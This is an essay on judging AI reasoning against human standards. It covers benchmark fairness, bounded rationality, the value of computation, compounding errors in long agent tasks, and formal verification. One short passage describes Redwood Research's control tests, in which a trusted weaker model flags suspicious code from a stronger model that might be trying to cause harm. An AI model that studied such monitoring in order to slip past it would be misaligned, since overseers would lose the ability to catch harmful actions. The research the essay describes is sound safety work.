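According to the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people's answers to survey questions agree across paraphrases about 85% of the time. Of the nine models tested, one scored about 90% and the other eight scored 100%. The questions were about values and have no right answer, but the results show that perfect consistency would be an odd test of whether a model reasons like a person.

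### What makes a comparison fair?

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that machines deserve the same benefit of the doubt that L. Jonathan Cohen gave people. A machine can fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because something about the test kept it from using an ability it has. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf likewise warn against assuming that a model lacks the underlying competence just because it fails at something people can do.

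Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 216 deduction problems and allowed only a very short answer to each. It got 72% right, and most of its errors came from drawing a conclusion when nothing followed. After seeing eight worked examples, it got 96% right. The first result alone would have suggested that GPT-4 couldn't recognise when nothing follows. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is long obsolete, but newer models could be misjudged in the same way.

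The second result is also open to doubt, because the eight examples covered the eight patterns in the test. GPT-4 may have needed the examples only to understand what the researchers wanted, or it may have matched each problem to the nearest example. Worked examples don't always help, since four of them lowered the models' average accuracy by about 3.6 points in Poddar and colleagues' study. A fair comparison would give people and models the same examples, because people would probably improve too after seeing eight solved problems.

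People and models should also be given the same task. In another of Wason's experiments, participants try to discover a hidden rule that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 obey, by proposing other sets of three numbers and learning whether these obey it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the experiment for models and lists three differences from the original. People could choose when to test a set of numbers and when to guess the rule, whereas the models had to alternate. People learned whether a guess was right, but the models got no immediate feedback on guesses. People stopped when they found the rule, gave up or ran out of time, while the models continued for a fixed number of turns. These changes made the models' behaviour easier to score, but make it hard to say whether a model did better or worse than a person.

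There is no obvious way to equate a minute of human thought with a page of a model's working, so researchers have to report a model's results for several amounts of reasoning. In Humanity's First Exam, people worked at their own pace and took about a minute per question. GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen answers right for 74.3% of families with the least reasoning that Kelly and colleagues allowed it, and for 92.4% with the most. For problems involving arithmetic or symbol manipulation, the figure rose from 57% to 98%.

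Neither the people nor the models could use tools, which made the test fair but artificial. People worked with a pen or a plain text file, without a calculator or even copy and paste, and three out of four made a mistake when listing the capital letters in one sentence. Few people would call that a failure of reasoning. In ordinary work, a person would use a computer for such a task, and a model would write a short program.

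Even when the conditions match, researchers have to decide which answers count as correct. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, wrote 200 problems that follow ten patterns of inference, some of which are valid in textbook logic but sound wrong, or the reverse:

| Inference | Textbook logic | Everyday judgment |
|---|---|---|
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Invalid | Acceptable |
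| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Invalid | Acceptable |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Valid | Unacceptable |
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Valid | Unacceptable |

They tested open models from 2025 that reason at length, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The models were nearly perfect when logic and everyday judgment agreed. When the two conflicted, the models tended to follow logic and almost never gave the everyday answer to problems like the one about the blue car. Telling them to answer the way people naturally do helped only partly.

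Ozeki and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable everyday reasoners. But they asked whether one statement "follows from" another, and a logic teacher would accept most of the answers they counted as wrong. They also took their everyday labels from the literature in logic and linguistics, and haven't yet checked them against the judgments of a large number of people. The more worrying result is that the models couldn't fully switch standards when told to. People do this fairly easily. For example, a student who goes from a logic class to lunch understands that a waiter who offers cake or fruit is allowing them to choose cake.

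Finally, the choice of problems can favour either people or models. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if one of several earlier models had failed it at least once and at least three out of four people had solved the original version. Richardson and colleagues did nearly the opposite, keeping only problems on which their theory predicts that people will go wrong. The same model could therefore look worse than people on the first test and better than people on the second. Kelly and colleagues' results are still informative, because 16 of their 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, but the results don't show how often models fail easy questions in general.

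### Better than which people?

The verdict also depends on which people the models are compared with. Of the 14 models in the syllogism study, 11 scored higher than the 66% that people averaged in 1983. But the best student in the two samples that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe drew 85% of the valid conclusions, and only seven models scored higher. Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, therefore did better than a typical person but worse than a very good one. These scores understate the student's lead, because the students had to produce their own conclusions, while the models only had to judge conclusions they were given. Someone who just needs syllogisms checked can ignore both comparisons, since there are only 64 pairs of premises and a short program can store the right answers for all of them.

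The human score in Humanity's First Exam depends on which questions one counts. People solved 80.3% of the 315 original questions, but 90.8% of the 136 left after the team removed faulty questions and those that too few people solved. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on a single try, slightly better than the 90.8%. When a question counted only if the model answered it correctly sixteen times, its score was 73.7%, much worse than the human score.

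The second comparison isn't fair, because each person answered each original question only once and never saw the variants. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row for only 21% of families. If the same person always failed the same families, the figure would be about 91%. The real figure is probably between these two, and Claude Fable 5.2's 73.7% could be above or below it.

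## How should the standard vary with the cost of errors and of thinking?

The right standard for a model depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how much thinking time it takes to avoid them. One mistake in a thousand would be excellent for a program that recommends restaurants but alarming for one that lands aircraft. So even a fair comparison with people would not show whether a model reasons well enough to use.

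Savage saw that a fully rational gambler would have to calculate a remote digit of π before betting on it, but added that this would be wasteful if the calculation cost more than the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he suspected but could not prove that any theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

### When is it worth thinking more?

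In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed a rule called satisficing, in which an agent sets a minimum standard and takes the first option that meets it instead of comparing every option. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone who needs a hotel room for a conference and takes the first one they find that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast.

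Satisficing saves effort but can lead to odd choices. The same traveller would reject an excellent $100 room six miles away, then book a barely adequate one for $149. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Thorstad avoids this paradox by judging an answer separately from the policy that produced it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Their answer is irrational, but people who double-checked every quick answer would get little else done, so a sensible policy allows some mistakes.

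Satisficing also gives an agent no rule for how high to set the minimum. Someone who buys the first car on the lot has probably set it too low. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that finding the right minimum may be as hard as finding the best car.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more precise rule in 1991. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then chooses any further computations optimally, minus the cost of all that computing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

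Suppose it costs £200 to move the furniture out of the cellar, and a flood would do £1,000 of damage if the furniture stayed. Moving it is then the better choice whenever the owner's credence in a flood is above 0.2. Now suppose that one more inference would settle whether the cellar will flood:

| Credence in a flood | Expected cost without the inference | Expected cost with it | Most the inference is worth |
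|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £10 (leave the furniture) | £2 | £8 |
| 0.2 | £200 (either choice) | £40 | £160 |
| 0.3 | £200 (move it) | £60 | £140 |
| 0.95 | £200 (move it) | £190 | £10 |

In the third row, an owner who makes the inference has a 30% chance of learning of a flood and paying £200 for the move, and a 70% chance of learning that they can safely do nothing. The average cost is £60, which is £140 less than the cost of moving, so the inference is worth making if it takes less than £140 worth of the owner's time. In the first row, an owner whose time is worth £20 an hour should spend at most 24 minutes on the inference. If the furniture and the move both cost a hundred times as much, the limit would be 40 hours.

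An inference that can't change the decision is worth nothing by itself, but it can have value as part of a series. Suppose the owner's credence is 0.3, and each inference raises or lowers it by 0.05 with equal probability. One inference can't bring it below 0.2, so the owner would move the furniture whatever the result. But three inferences have a one-in-eight chance of lowering it to 0.15, where leaving the furniture saves £50 on average, so together they are worth £6.25. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that an agent that looks only one computation ahead never continues when it should stop, but may stop too early.

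They also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing the answer divided by the cost of one computation. In the third row of the table, if each step costs £10, the owner should take no more than 14 steps on average. A particular case may need more, for example if the evidence stays evenly balanced.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Thorstad describes the resulting regress, in which someone deciding how much to save for retirement must first choose a method for deciding, and before that, a method for choosing that method.

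### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging the agent's whole program instead of its separate thoughts. Their definition, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, starts with a machine M, the set L of all programs that M can run, and a class of environments E, each with a probability. A utility function scores everything that happens in an environment, and V(l, M, E) is the average score when M runs program l. **A program is bounded-optimal for M in E if it belongs to L and no other program in L has a higher V.**

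The score already accounts for the time spent thinking, because the world keeps changing while the machine computes. The definition also sets an attainable standard. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) points out that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must achieve the highest score.

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine can use one of three procedures to make a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and is worth 0.21 on average, while the 5-second procedure is worth 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure is again the better choice, worth 0.455 on average compared with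 0.375 for the 5-second one.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same idea to people. A way of making a decision is resource-rational if it has the highest expected utility of any the human brain could use, after subtracting for the time and mental effort it takes. People don't have to work out the best way themselves, because much of the selection has already happened through evolution and experience. For some choices where information is hard to get, the resource-rational method is satisficing with an adjustable minimum. But people don't always find the best balance. In some experiments on perception, they gathered more evidence than was worthwhile before answering.

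Lieder and Griffiths offer resource rationality as a method for modeling the mind, not as a new standard for judging people. This is probably wise because, as Russell notes, someone who makes enough assumptions about the limits of human hardware can present people's mistakes as the product of a very well-designed program.

The best program is usually hard to find, as Oesterheld and colleagues objected. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian prove that some very simple agents are bounded-optimal, but admit that they can't identify the best chess program for such a computer. They therefore propose a weaker standard. Roughly, a program passes if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would let it do at least as well as any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex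 environments. It is easier to prove that a program meets this standard, but the increase may be large, and an owner who needs an answer soon can't wait for a faster computer.

The verdict also depends on the environments and the utility function. Suppose the cellar floods one night in a thousand, and a program that ignores floods loses £1 a night on average. A program that always predicted them correctly would save 80p of that, so if its calculations cost £1 a night, ignoring floods is better. If floods were ten times as common, predicting them would save £8 a night, and ignoring them would be much worse. Bounded optimality also doesn't specify whose losses the utility function should count. If a flood would damage the neighbour's house too, a designer who counted only the owner's losses would build an agent that thinks too little.

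### How errors add up

Longer tasks need more reliable steps. If each step has a 0.001 chance of error, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, then 1,000 steps all succeed with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Suppose checks catch nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them. The remaining error rate is 0.0001, and the probability of success rises to about 0.90:

| Number of steps | Error rate 0.001 | Error rate 0.0001 | Error rate 0.00001 |
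|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

If each check costs £1, checking all 1,000 steps is worthwhile when success is worth more than about £1,860. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that small improvements matter more than they seem. Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task it can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 690.

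Real errors are seldom independent, which can make long tasks easier or harder. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.001, but all the errors occur in the one run out of a hundred where the agent misunderstands its instructions. Then 99% of runs succeed. But an early mistake can cause later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who put wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier steps and found that its later answers became less accurate.

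*Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured how success varied with task length in 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would succeed at 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded at only 22%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in a mistake once they have made it. However, the ten models' average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones and was 52.1% on very long ones, so errors don't always lead to more errors.

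In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) measured tasks by how long they take people and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he later concluded that the chance of failure per minute probably falls as the task continues, possibly because the runs still going after an hour are mostly the easier ones. If the chance does fall, agents do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted.

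The right standard depends heavily on whether agents notice their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* discusses 2,518 runs in which agents rarely noticed their mistakes and often failed to recover from the first one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that asking a model to correct its own reasoning without an outside check doesn't reliably help and can make the reasoning worse. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the better model's few errors were harder to spot.

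Systems designed around error correction can do far better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing such a task with no uncorrected errors by dividing it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. Without correction, an agent with an error rate of 0.001 per step would have less than one chance in 10^434 of completing a million steps correctly.

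One way to correct errors is to run five copies of a model on each step and accept the majority's answer. If each copy independently makes an error on one step in 1,000, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million steps, and a million-step task succeeds 99% of the time. But copies of a model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If all five are wrong together once in 10,000 steps, a task of only a thousand steps succeeds 90% of the time.

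### A human standard, or a higher or lower one?

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) defends the human standard on philosophical grounds. It argues that AI researchers want to build agents that reason as people do, so their standard of rationality ultimately rests on a description of human reasoning. It grants that some areas of AI, such as machine translation, have other aims. Russell rejects the human standard because much of what people do is an accident of evolution and there may be better ways to reason. He seems right at least about deduction, since nobody would want a program that checks contracts to copy people's belief bias.

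A better practical argument for the human standard is that replacing a person with an equally reliable machine does no harm, while waiting for a better machine may. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made this case for self-driving cars in 2017. They compared allowing the cars on American roads once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, the earlier start saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

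Their comparison counts average deaths, but those who want a higher standard for AI reply that averages leave out how its errors differ from human ones. One difference is that copies of the same program tend to make the same errors. If ten employers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, but it rises to one in ten if they all use the same program with that error rate. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared program can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Using different programs helps, but their errors may still coincide. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written independently for the same task and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

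Scale is a weaker argument for stricter AI standards than it first appears. A model that answers ten million questions a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes 10,000 mistakes, but people answering the same questions with an error rate of 1% would make 100,000. Speed is more worrying, because a fast system can make many mistakes before anyone intervenes. In August 2012, a faulty program at an American trading firm lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes.

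Adversaries are another reason for a higher standard, because a low average error rate gives little protection when someone else chooses the questions. The bookmaker in the Dutch book argument needs only one inconsistency, and can look for it in a program by asking millions of questions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though ordinary amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, then learned its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

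People also have institutions that correct their mistakes, such as appeal courts and scientific journals. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people's bias in defending their own views does little harm when others look for the flaws. An agent that works outside such institutions may need to be more reliable than the person it replaces.

The same point supports a lower standard for agents whose work others will check. Failed proofs, for example, do little harm if a proof checker rejects them. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research tested safeguards even for a model that might be trying to cause harm. In one test, a weaker model that they trusted read the stronger model's code and picked out the most suspicious parts for people to inspect.

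Such arrangements work only if the checkers can keep up. If a person needed ten minutes to check each answer, ten million answers a day would keep about 200,000 people busy full time. Checkers can use the value of computation to decide which answers to check. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and a check catches nine errors in ten, paying £1 for the check is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about £1,100. If a mistake would cost £1 million, the same check is worth up to £900.

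### Requiring a proof

Engineers already vary their standards in this way. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has four levels for equipment that must work continuously. The lowest allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest up to one in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years. But Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that nobody can test software for long enough to confirm such low failure rates.

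Some researchers therefore want formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, for AI systems that could do great harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only reliable way to control very capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and others described three things a safety guarantee needs: a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that can prove the system meets the specification under that model.

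Formal verification works well when the relevant part of the world is simple. Engineers used it for the software that runs the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. The trains stay on their tracks, and a collision is fairly easy to define.

The usual reply is that most of the world is much harder to specify. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model people, bodies or societies accurately enough to prove that an AI system will not harm them. Foster (2026) describes the same difficulty in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, but does not reject verification. Today's AI agents work out what to do as they go, in environments nobody can fully specify in advance.

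Supporters can answer that a proof need not cover everything. Proving that an agent will never cause a flood would take an accurate model of the whole valley. But engineers could prove that the sluice gate's software never opens the gate while a sensor reads above a certain mark, regardless of what the agent sending the commands has concluded. Someone would still have to make sure that the sensor works.
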